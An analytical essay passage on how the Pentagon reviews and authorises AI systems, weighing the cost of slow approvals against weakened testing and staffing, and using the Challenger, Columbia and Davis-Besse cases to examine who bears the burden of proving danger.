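The first premise is surely true in some cases, but nobody knows how often. Kroger's account is the most vivid evidence for it, but it is hard to check because neither the podcast that Carroll quotes nor the magazine article identifies the incident. The article is a paid advertisement for Kroger's company, Rise8, which sells faster authorization. Carroll writes only that civilians "may have died" because of the delay.

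Even if every detail is right, the ATO was only part of the problem. Kroger traced the failure to requirements written eight years before the incident. Developers finished the software a year before the incident, so going from requirements to finished software took about seven years and the wait for approval took one. Approval within a month could still have put the software into use in time, but so could finishing development a year earlier. The advertisement also blames how the Pentagon buys software as much as how it approves it.

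Carroll looked for baseline data on approval times in public and internal government records and found none, either for the whole process or for any stage of it. The available estimates differ widely:

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Porchia and Finkenstadt | Expected time for an ATO | 6 to 18 months, sometimes 24 |
| A cybersecurity firm's survey, cited by Carroll | 20 projects at several federal organisations | Up to 36 months |
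| Rise8's advertisement | Authorization at the Department of Veterans Affairs, before and after reform | 568 days, then 90 |
| Abstract of a talk, from IT Revolution | Time to bring a first version into use at the same department, before and after reform | More than 450 days, then under 90 |

Part of the difference comes from when people start counting. Program managers count from the award of the contract, contractors from the day they receive clear requirements, and authorizing officials from the day a complete application arrives. The same project could therefore take two years by its manager's count and three months by that of the official who signed the ATO.

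It is also unclear which part of the process takes the most time. Carroll thinks newcomers lose most of their time in the first half, before they have put any controls in place, but she bases this on practitioners' experiences and calls her breakdown illustrative. A guest post in Military Embedded Systems, which argues for hiring more technical assessors, attributes more than 80% of the time to queues, based on studies of several organisations. Both could be right about different projects, but they imply different remedies. Faster decisions by authorizing officials would do little for a team that has spent six months looking for one.

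Better timing data still wouldn't show that reviews are too slow. Nine months may be worth the wait if the review finds a way for an enemy to take over the drones, and even two weeks may be wasted if the review finds nothing because the assessor doesn't understand AI. Judging the process would require figures on the faults that reviews catch and the good systems they delay. Section 1521 also requires reports to Congress twice a year on ATO decisions and denials, which may supply some of these figures.

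### Slow reviews and sound objections

In the swarm's case, some of the objections were reasonable, and some of the delays involved no objection at all.

| What held up the swarm | Did an official object? | Would a duty to give reasons help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an authorizing official | No | No |
| Getting access to the requirements | No | No |
| Demand for every control at once | Yes, fearing that security work would stop after approval | Yes, the manager could answer the fear |
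| Months in the queue | No | Only if officials must explain delays as well as refusals |
| Application returned | Yes, because a document was missing | Yes, if the document turned out not to matter |
| Army's refusal to reuse the assessment | Yes, over controls and methods | Yes, if the Army's use of the swarm was really the same |

The official who insisted on every control may have been right. By Carroll's own account, program managers and contractors have little reason to spend money on security once they have their ATO, and the ATO is the official's only real leverage over them. The one-year limit also made sense, because a team without funding can't keep fixing its software. If the official had been required to write these reasons down, the manager would have seen that they were serious and might have offered something in return, such as a contract that paid for the remaining controls.

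Compliance theater complicates the case for faster approvals. If assessors complete checklists without understanding the system, their objections and approvals both deserve less weight. Speeding up such a review would get the swarm into the field sooner without establishing whether it was safe. Carroll recognises this and wants better testing. She rejects a Defense Innovation Board proposal to skip compliance checks before approval, because a financial penalty can't undo the loss of sensitive data.

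Requiring officials to explain delays could also cause more delays. An authorizing official with hundreds of systems and a few staff might spend review time writing explanations. If the queue is long because there are too few qualified people, most delays will have that same explanation, and the official won't be able to fix the shortage.

### Giving reasons without proving danger

Suppose a reviewer writes that nobody has tested whether an enemy could take control of the drones by imitating their radio commands, and that the test would take two weeks. This doesn't prove that the drones are dangerous, but it is a good reason to wait because it is specific, the manager can dispute it, and the team can run the test.

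Reviewers who only have to give reasons can keep the swarm on the ground until the team runs the test or someone with authority accepts the risk. If they have to prove danger instead, the swarm flies unless they can show that an enemy could take control of it, and they may not have the drones or the two weeks to do that.

The argument from the harm of delay supports only the first of these duties. Its premises are about officials who give too little weight to the harm of waiting, and a written explanation addresses that. They don't show that a reviewer is better placed than the developer to find out whether the drones are safe, or that a system should go ahead when the evidence is unclear. Someone who wants reviewers to prove danger needs a further argument, for instance that delay does so much harm in a particular war that the military should use even untested drones.

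The gap between the official's threshold and the institution's also depends on how hard it is for the official to refuse. In the earlier example, the official's threshold was 2.4% and the institution's was 20%. If writing and defending a refusal puts a burden of 1.8 on the official, on the same made-up scale, the official's threshold rises to exactly 20% and the bias disappears. If the burden is 3, because superiors treat every refusal as disloyal, the threshold rises to about 32%. The official would then approve a swarm with a 25% chance of a serious fault, which the institution should hold back. A good reason should be easier to defend than a bad one, but only if the reader is willing to be persuaded.

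## The case that calling reviews blockers weakens a needed check

Critics of the January memo mostly worry that officials will approve systems they should hold back, but they disagree about what would cause this. Legal critics blame the memo, because it describes checks as obstacles and lets a board waive them. Others were glad to see many of those checks go, and instead blame the Pentagon's shortage of people who can test AI systems.

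### From baseline to exception

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), an article from George Washington University's law school, argues that the memo converts governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". Jessica Tillipman, the school's associate dean for government procurement law, has made much the same case in an interview and an essay.

The argument starts from the memo's view that the Pentagon can go faster only by checking less. The article takes "blockers" in its harsher sense, in which authorizations to operate (ATOs), testing and contracting processes are themselves the obstacles.

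Earlier Pentagon policy denied such a trade-off. The department's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy, held that people adopt AI faster when they have reason to trust it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the plan in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026). *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy officer, quotes the 2022 policy as rejecting a "final check-in-the-box before fielding" because assurance was supposed to continue throughout a system's life. If that policy was right, waiving a test could slow adoption.

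The article then turns to waivers. A requirement that the Barrier Removal Board can waive is still formally the baseline, because a team has to comply until it gets an exemption. But its practical effect depends largely on how readily the Board grants exemptions. Suppose a security test takes six weeks, and a team that wants a waiver waits two weeks for the Board's monthly meeting. If the Board grants nine requests in ten, asking for a waiver takes 2.6 weeks on average, since one team in ten still has to run the test. With these numbers, asking is faster on average than testing whenever the Board grants more than a third of requests. Teams would come to treat the test as optional, and a reviewer who wanted it would have to argue for it each time.

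Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how many waivers the Board has granted, so this part of the argument is a prediction. In Kirkland's *Professor* (2026), an article for a contractors' news site, Tillipman points out that the memo doesn't mention compensating controls, the safeguards that replace a skipped requirement. For example, the Board could let a team skip the security test but keep its AI agent off any network that holds secrets. The memo neither prevents nor requires such conditions.

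Courtney has a different complaint, that the Board deals with blockers one at a time, after they arise, and gives the services no standing way to accept a model that another service has certified. A general rule would probably save teams more time than a series of waivers, and would leave less to negotiate.

### "Any lawful use"

The memo also gives the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, so that vendors can't forbid uses that the law allows. Suppose a vendor's terms ban the use of its model to pick targets without human approval. Under those terms, the Pentagon has to persuade the vendor before it can use the model that way. If the ban is removed, the vendor can no longer block the use, and the Pentagon has to work out for itself whether it is safe. The law school's article describes this as moving responsibility for managing risk to the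 government. The government may be the right place for that responsibility, but the change gives its staff more to do.

Tillipman goes further in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), arguing that under an "any lawful use" baseline, officials have to justify and negotiate oversight. She told Kirkland that this affects audit rights, data rights and testing obligations in every AI purchase. But the clause itself seems to limit only what a vendor can forbid, so the Pentagon could reject all limits on use and still demand test results. Her point is that, in bargaining, an official under pressure to sign quickly may drop any term they have to argue for.

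One case gives this some support. OpenAI negotiated an agreement with the Pentagon over a few days in February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed". The company then announced new wording on domestic surveillance. According to Tillipman, public backlash prompted the change, not a formal legal or governance review. A hurried contract can therefore leave out something important, although in this case the missing term was a limit on use, not a test.

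The memo also adds to contracting officers' work by making "model objectivity" a primary criterion for purchases without defining it. It gives officers no method for deciding which of two models is more objective. Tillipman expects losing bidders to file protests, formal challenges to a contract award. If she is right, those protests will slow some of the purchases the memo was meant to speed up.

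These steps all require more judgment from officials, who must decide whether a waiver is wise, a use is safe or a model is objective. The article's last premise is that the officials with the experience to do this are leaving through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. It concludes that the gap between the power to waive requirements and the capacity for oversight is "not a policy choice but a procurement integrity risk", and that the risk will grow as more staff leave. Leaders are entitled to accept more risk in exchange for speed, but they can hardly make that choice if nobody left in the office can tell them what the skipped test would have found.

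### How many people have left

Staff did leave, though the figures don't show how many were the staff the article discusses. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that the Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, about 10% of the total. GAO found that the department had not evaluated the effects. Dawn Locke, who led that review, told DefenseScoop (2026) that a "key takeaway" was the role of the Deferred Resignation Program, a government-wide buyout offer. Because staff choose whether to take a buyout, an office has limited control over which skills it loses.

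Some offices lost far more than 10%, a cut that would probably not cripple many offices if spread evenly. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its authorized civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, or by about three-quarters, and gave it seven days to end its contractor support. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* takes these figures from a memo that GAO reviewed. Other accounts put the cut at roughly half the staff, perhaps because some authorized posts were already empty or because those accounts include military personnel.

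By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects in one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing programmes. The others may still have been tested, since the services have their own testers, but the office's staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid legally required tests.

Hegseth ordered that cut eight months before the January memo, so the memo can't have caused it. But he was responsible for both, and both may reflect the same view of oversight as a cost. His order to the test office projected savings of $300 million a year.

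### Capacity before wording

The barriers the Board removed were "long overdue for removal", according to Jordan Kane, a fellow at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, they call that work "necessary, but insufficient", because a waiver lets a team skip a test but doesn't show whether the system works.

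Kane and Chaudhry point to the memo's flagship projects. The Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations, and by mid-August it had not said where the projects stood. If slow reviews had been the main obstacle, six months with a Barrier Removal Board should have helped. They think the department is short of other things, including engineers, computing power and usable data. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Reviews may still have been holding the projects up, or the projects may simply have been hard, but it is difficult to tell without a statement from the department.

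Kane and Chaudhry worry most about evaluation. Before May 1, only one company was authorized to supply the most advanced AI models to the department's most highly classified networks. That day, the department increased the number to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in evaluation staff or equipment. If each company released four models a year and a team needed a month to test each one, the team would spend four months a year testing one company's models. With eight companies, it would have 32 models to test and time for only 12. The team could test each model less thoroughly or leave 20 untested, or the department could wait for the tests.

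The Pentagon often relies on vendors' own benchmarks. In the latest public test of Maven, the military's main AI system for finding targets, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That test dates from 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that the 60% figure is probably a poor guide to the current system. Kane and Chaudhry complain that nobody has published a newer test. They report that US Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

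They also argue that better testing would speed up adoption, because commanders field only what they trust. The 2022 Responsible AI plan makes the same argument, and it is probably true of some commanders. But in their own historical example, people trusted a system too much. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and their operators had learned to trust them unconditionally. An untested AI system could therefore go into wide use without anyone in the field rejecting it, so the department can't count on users to make up for missing tests.

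### What the auditors found

GAO's October report supports the claim about capacity, though more narrowly than its best-known figure suggests. The report covers the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). CDAO officials said the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", while also streamlining policy barriers. An office with that task should appeal to people on both sides of the argument over whether reviews are blockers.

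As Oliverio reported, the division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized the ten, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the findings. The restructuring followed an August 2025 decision to move the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under Emil Michael. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move created an opportunity "to move much more quickly". He may be right even if most of the division's positions stay vacant.

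GAO also looked at the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department are supposed to solve problems together. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had difficulties that collaboration could have eased. The council has since resumed meeting but still lacks a charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan.

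Most of this happened before the January memo. The council stopped meeting under the Biden administration, and GAO counted the division's staff only a month after the memo came out. The Pentagon's AI staffing problems are also older than the memo. In August 2024 it still had not fully identified its AI workforce, so it responded to an earlier GAO recommendation with a plan to finish labelling its AI jobs by September 2026. GAO had heard nothing more by September 2025. The October report is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon lacked people for this work, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the effect of the word "blockers".

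Nor do seven vacancies mean that the Pentagon has lost 70% of its AI reviewers. The division mostly provides guidance and tools, and leaves it to the services and agencies to apply them. GAO surveyed ten of these in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports mixed results:

| Question about the project | Reassuring answers | Other answers |
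|---|---|---|
| Has the component set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes | 1 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs? | 7 yes | 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes | 4 no |

Four of the ten also reported that none of their project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. GAO cautions that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 projects by February 2026. Still, the survey suggests that setting up a committee is easier than working out what could go wrong with a particular system.

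### The reply from continuity

Two people with long experience of Pentagon AI policy see less cause for alarm in the president's June memorandum, NSPM-11. Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he did not see it as "a dramatic break" and thought it emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found "a lot more continuity here than change" behind the rhetoric. Both spoke to Breaking Defense for *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Horowitz's view carries some weight because he helped write the Biden-era policies the administration was denouncing and so had reason to be offended.

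The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes human oversight and accountability frameworks as guardrails that the Trump administration has embraced. If that is right, the administration has not given up on checking AI, at least in its written policy.

But Shanahan and Horowitz were discussing NSPM-11, not Hegseth's memo or the Barrier Removal Board. Shanahan also warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". He thought much would depend on how Hegseth rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which NSPM-11 required him to do within 90 days. He thought modest changes were feasible in that time but doubted that anyone could do a sweeping overhaul properly.

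Kane and Chaudhry read the same memorandum and were less reassured. They agree that it makes assurance a priority but point out that it names no office to provide that assurance and directs no funding to the work. They disagree with Horowitz less than it seems, because the Pentagon could keep its testing policy unchanged and still do much less testing if the people who used to do it have gone.

### Wording or staff

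*Governance as a "Blocker"* includes the loss of staff in its argument, and Kane and Chaudhry accept that the memo creates pressure to hurry. The two accounts differ over which problem would remain if someone fixed the other. If Hegseth abolished the Board and stopped using the word "blocker", but hired nobody, the drone swarm from Carroll's example would again need every test, and its manager would have to wait for testers who may not exist. If he instead tripled the number of testers and left the memo unchanged, the testers would find more faults, but a manager in a hurry could still ask the Board to waive the test.

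The pressure to adopt AI quickly may do harm in another way, even in a well-staffed office. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that this pressure can "reduce institutional tolerance for deep evaluation". They don't measure this effect. Research in psychology and management on why employees keep quiet is a better place to look for evidence.

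So far, the critics have observed more about capacity than about the effects of the memo's wording:

| Claim | Who makes it | Observed or predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon has lost staff who oversee or test systems | The law school's article; Kane and Chaudhry | Observed, but not measured for acquisition staff |
| Demonstrations missed the July deadline | Kane and Chaudhry | Observed |
| Evaluation has not grown along with the number of vendors | Kane and Chaudhry | Observed by them, without a published count of evaluators |
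| Waivers make requirements negotiable | The law school's article | The power exists; its effect is a prediction |
| The undefined "objectivity" criterion will lead to protests | Tillipman | Predicted |
| An operator will approve a strike on a building that a model misidentified | Kane and Chaudhry | Predicted |
| Pressure for speed reduces tolerance for deep evaluation | Annett and Giordano | Predicted |

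This is partly because staff are easier to count than waivers that nobody publishes, so the table doesn't show that the wording is harmless.

The remedies differ too. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts, rather than contract negotiators, to settle questions such as domestic surveillance and lethal targeting. In *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026), she also criticises a proposed contract clause for civilian agencies as "overburdened", although she thinks it addresses real gaps in testing and transparency. The Board couldn't waive a new law, but Congress has already tried legislating. Kane and Chaudhry report that the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 provided for a place to test AI safely, a team to assess models and a committee to oversee them. By August all the deadlines had passed, and the department had set up none of the three.

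Kane and Chaudhry propose a separate flagship project for workforce, computing power, data and evaluation, with a budget and access to the Board. They also want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and research centres. GAO's more modest recommendations are a charter for the council and a plan for the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but has not published a completion date for either.

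The sharpest practical conflict is over ATOs. The law school's article lists them among the core oversight mechanisms that the memo puts at risk. Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional security approval the default for AI models that change often, because a full review may describe a version that is already out of date. They would not relax a separate test of whether the model does what its vendor claims. Under their plan, a model could pass its security review within weeks but stay out of a targeting unit until someone had compared its accuracy with that of human analysts.

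The shortage of testers also makes the burden of proof more important. In the launch example, the burden decided the outcome only when the evidence left a lot of doubt. A department with plenty of evaluators could probably shift the burden to reviewers and still get many decisions right, because the evidence would usually be clear. But the Pentagon has given its Board the power to waive requirements while it has few people to produce that evidence, so more of its decisions will depend on who has to prove the case.

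## Can objectors prove danger in time? Challenger, Columbia and Davis-Besse

When evidence is scarce, whoever has to prove the case will often lose, even if they are right. The Pentagon's critics fear this will happen to reviewers. Investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents and the damaged Davis-Besse nuclear reactor concluded that this had already happened to people who had a specific worry and only hours, days or weeks to support it.

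### The night before Challenger's launch

Two booster rockets, made by Morton Thiokol in Utah, helped lift each space shuttle off the ground. The boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint so that hot gas couldn't escape. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters. Before every flight, contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready, so the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to launch.

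On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch of the shuttle Challenger. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers spent the afternoon making charts and presented them to NASA managers by teleconference that evening. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, later took testimony from many of those on the call.

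Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the O-ring seals, argued that cold rubber would be slower to close the gap in a joint, just as a brick fills a crack less easily than a sponge does. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He couldn't, but he said he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported the engineers.

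George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words. He said his point was that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one.

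Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, but the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger took off the next morning, a joint in its right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

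Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but the company couldn't. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that the engineers had to prove the danger "beyond a shadow of a doubt", the reverse of a normal review.

Others remembered the call differently. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to his thinking, Hardy thought the discussion was much like earlier ones, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

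The formal rule was still to hold the launch by default. Hardy had just said that he wouldn't launch without Thiokol's agreement, so Kilminster could have stopped the launch by repeating what he had said half an hour earlier. But Thiokol's managers had come to believe that they needed much stronger evidence to say no. The Pentagon's January memo also leaves most reviewers their formal power to refuse. Challenger suggests that this power may not protect them much if an important customer or superior is appalled when they use it.

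### What the engineers knew

Flight 51-C, which had launched in January 1985 after unusually cold weather, worried the engineers most. In two of its joints, hot gas had got past the first O-ring before the ring sealed, a problem known as blow-by. But other evidence counted against this concern.

| Evidence | Result | Did it support a delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 51-C, O-rings at 53°F | Blow-by left jet-black grease around 80° and 110° of two joints | Yes |
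| Flight 61-A, O-rings at 75°F | Blow-by again, but with less soot and a lighter colour | No, it suggested that temperature wasn't the cause |
| Bench test of how fast a squeezed ring springs back | Kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F | Yes |
| Four booster firings on the ground at 47–50°F | The O-rings held | No |
| Two gas tests at 30°F, using a full-size ring but not a real joint | The ring appeared to seal in time | No |
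| Rings with pieces cut out of them | Sealed with 0.125 inches missing; the worst erosion in this type of joint had been 0.053 inches | No |

A joint had to seal within a fraction of a second, so the bench test looks alarming. But the ring also lost contact at 75°F, and the shuttle had flown many times in warm weather without trouble, so the test may have left out something that helped in flight. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, which Boisjoly co-wrote, suggests that gas pressure might have pushed the rings into place.

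Flight 61-A hurt the engineers' case most, because its O-rings had let gas through on a warm day. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware himself, answered that the soot on 51-C was far worse. When someone asked for more data, he said he had none, though he and Thompson had been trying to get more since October.

The Rogers Commission found that managers had made the mistake of comparing only the flights with O-ring damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no clear pattern. When all flights were included, O-rings had shown heat damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below.

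If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300 (35 of the 10,626 ways to pick four flights from 24). This somewhat overstates the evidence because the cutoff was chosen after seeing the results. Still, anyone with a list of temperatures could have made the comparison by hand.

### Could they have met the burden?

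The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. In its introduction, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, they ask what would have proved that launching was unsafe. Because O-ring damage is partly a matter of chance, they answered with a probability. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve to the share of failures at each temperature, and included the flights without damage. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure at 31°F, their figure for the launch temperature, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

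On those estimates, waiting for 60°F would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points. Launching in the cold would have made sense only if waiting did more than 11% as much harm as losing the shuttle and its crew. A delay of a few days can hardly have done that much harm, and early that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy seems to have been worried instead about a permanent 53°F rule that could ground shuttles all winter, but he could have postponed one launch without accepting that rule.

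The 13% figure is less certain than it looks, because nobody had flown a shuttle below 53°F. Draper (1995) compared six models of how temperature and other factors affect erosion of the first O-ring. Five matched past flights about equally well but gave different predictions for 31°F. Combining all six, Draper found a 90% probability that the chance of erosion in any one joint was between 33% and 100%. The sixth, in which temperature had no effect, started with the same probability as the others and ended with 0.5%. The data were therefore enough to reject the claim that cold didn't matter, but not to show how much it mattered. Draper still agreed with the 1989 paper that the risk of launching was unacceptable.

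Later statisticians were more doubtful about the method. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step from 53°F to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" and argue for combining the flight data with expert judgment. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, argues that uncertainty outside the range of the data "cannot be data driven", so the answer depends partly on whether the decision maker is a pessimist or an optimist. NASA had asked Boisjoly for numbers, and he had offered his expert judgment about a temperature outside that range.

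Whether the engineers could have met the burden depends on what they had to prove. Lund thought he had to show that the motor wouldn't work. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that this was impossible. The two boosters had six such joints between them, and five held even on the morning of the accident, so the engineers could not have proved that the cold would always make a joint fail.

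The engineers might have shown that the risk was too high if they had had the temperature records and a few days. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, has argued that a single clear graph would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and his co-authors reply that the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures of only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for the rest in September 1985 and never received them. Calculating them would have been slow, because a ring's temperature depends on the weather over several days as well as at launch. Their account is hard to reconcile with the Rogers Commission's, in which managers compared the temperatures of all the damaged flights. Even if someone on the call had those figures, the engineers would also have had to know to plot temperature, which was one of many possible causes their September request covered.

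Under the normal rule, the engineers had already done enough. They had shown that there was no flight evidence that the joints would seal below 53°F, and the launch would be more than 20 degrees colder. Thiokol had to answer that point before certifying the boosters. Its managers mainly replied that the data were inconclusive, which would normally have been a reason to wait.

### How damage became normal

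In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it. This contradicts the popular story that managers broke safety rules and risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose NASA because she was looking for an organisation that had violated rules, and the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", but she changed her mind after reading the original documents.

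Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. The designers had expected no O-ring erosion. When the second shuttle flight came back with 0.053 inches of it, engineers studied the damage, attributed it to a flaw in the putty that protected the rings, and changed the putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so some erosion came to seem acceptable. Engineers then calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring could lose 0.095 inches and still seal, a margin of about 5%. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

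On one flight in April 1985, hot gas eroded 0.171 inches of the first ring in a nozzle joint, almost twice the supposed maximum. The ring had never sealed, and the gas had begun to erode the second one. Engineers explained this too, saying that the leak test before launch had used too little pressure to reveal a badly seated ring, and they raised the pressure for later tests. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. After an earlier pressure increase, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage had risen from 12% to 56%, and after the new one it rose to 88%. Witnesses from Thiokol and NASA told the Rogers Commission that they had known about this side effect.

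After the April flight, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for all six flights before Challenger. Vaughan argues that such waivers followed NASA's rules, although the popular story treats them as the clearest sign of recklessness. Mulloy described the constraint as a duty to present the problem at each readiness review and show that the latest damage was within past experience, rather than as a ban on launches.

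Vaughan also found that the engineers were not unanimous about Challenger and that many thought their own analysis was weak. Some of Boisjoly's testimony to the Rogers Commission fits this. He said that nobody in the room had spoken in favour of launching, but that only he and Thompson kept arguing strongly during the break. He added that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision.

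Her account doesn't clear NASA completely. Its rules also required booster managers to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, who apparently didn't know about this one. Five days before the accident, someone at Marshall marked the O-ring problem as closed, although nobody had fixed it, so the constraint didn't come up at Challenger's final booster reviews. Mulloy called the entry an error. It followed a request from Thiokol to close the problem, and the engineer who drafted that request told Rogers he did so "because I was asked to do it."

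If Vaughan is largely right, replacing the managers wouldn't have solved the problem, because conscientious people following the same procedure could have made the same decision. Normalization had also begun to shift the burden of proof long before the teleconference. When NASA treated any erosion as a fault, damage was reason enough to stop. Once NASA had accepted some erosion, an objector had to show that the next flight would be worse than the ones that had come back. Boisjoly tried to do that with evidence from two flights.

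Experiments on near misses suggest that past success is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If each of six flights had a 13% chance of disaster, all six would still return safely about 43% of the time.

### Columbia and the missing images

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. NASA had known for years that damage to the shuttle's heat shield could be dangerous. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* reports that the head of NASA's mission-safety office and some astronauts said in 1988 that they were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle during reentry.

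Engineers saw the foam strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. Their computer model was of little help because it was based on much smaller pieces of debris. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later counted three requests. Managers asked who had a mandatory need for the images, found nobody who would claim one, and dropped the idea. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing its crew of seven.

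The board's 2003 report found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, although NASA usually required proof that it was safe. To get the images, they had to show that the wing might be badly damaged, but the images were the best way to find that out. Without them, the engineers had little evidence of danger, and managers took the lack of evidence as reassurance.

A request to investigate should have to meet a much lower standard than a request to stop. Let c be the cost of an inspection, H the loss if the damage is fatal, and r the chance that finding the damage would avert that loss. If the inspection is reliable, it is worth doing when p, the chance of fatal damage, satisfies

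prH > c, or p > c / (rH)

Suppose losing the shuttle and its crew counts as a loss of 1,000, taking the images counts as a loss of 1, and a rescue would work half the time. Then the images are worth taking if the chance of fatal damage is above 0.2%. An engineer with film of a large object hitting the wing could probably have met that standard without further analysis.

A better argument for the managers is that if nothing could be done about a damaged wing, r in the formula is zero, and the images are worthless however likely the damage is. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, said during the mission that she didn't think much could be done. But a study for the board concluded that NASA might have saved the crew by hurrying another shuttle, Atlantis, into orbit, if it had discovered the damage early enough. A rescue would have been difficult and risky, so r may have been small,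 but it wasn't zero. NASA didn't look seriously for a way to rescue the crew because it hadn't established that they needed rescuing.

Vaughan, who worked with the board, attended a NASA luncheon after the board's report came out. According to Columbia Magazine, a woman there burst into tears and told her, "I can't believe we did this again."

### A reactor that stayed on

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant in Ohio, then run by FirstEnergy. In 2001, after dangerous cracks turned up at another plant in the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor lid, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its planned refuelling the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002.

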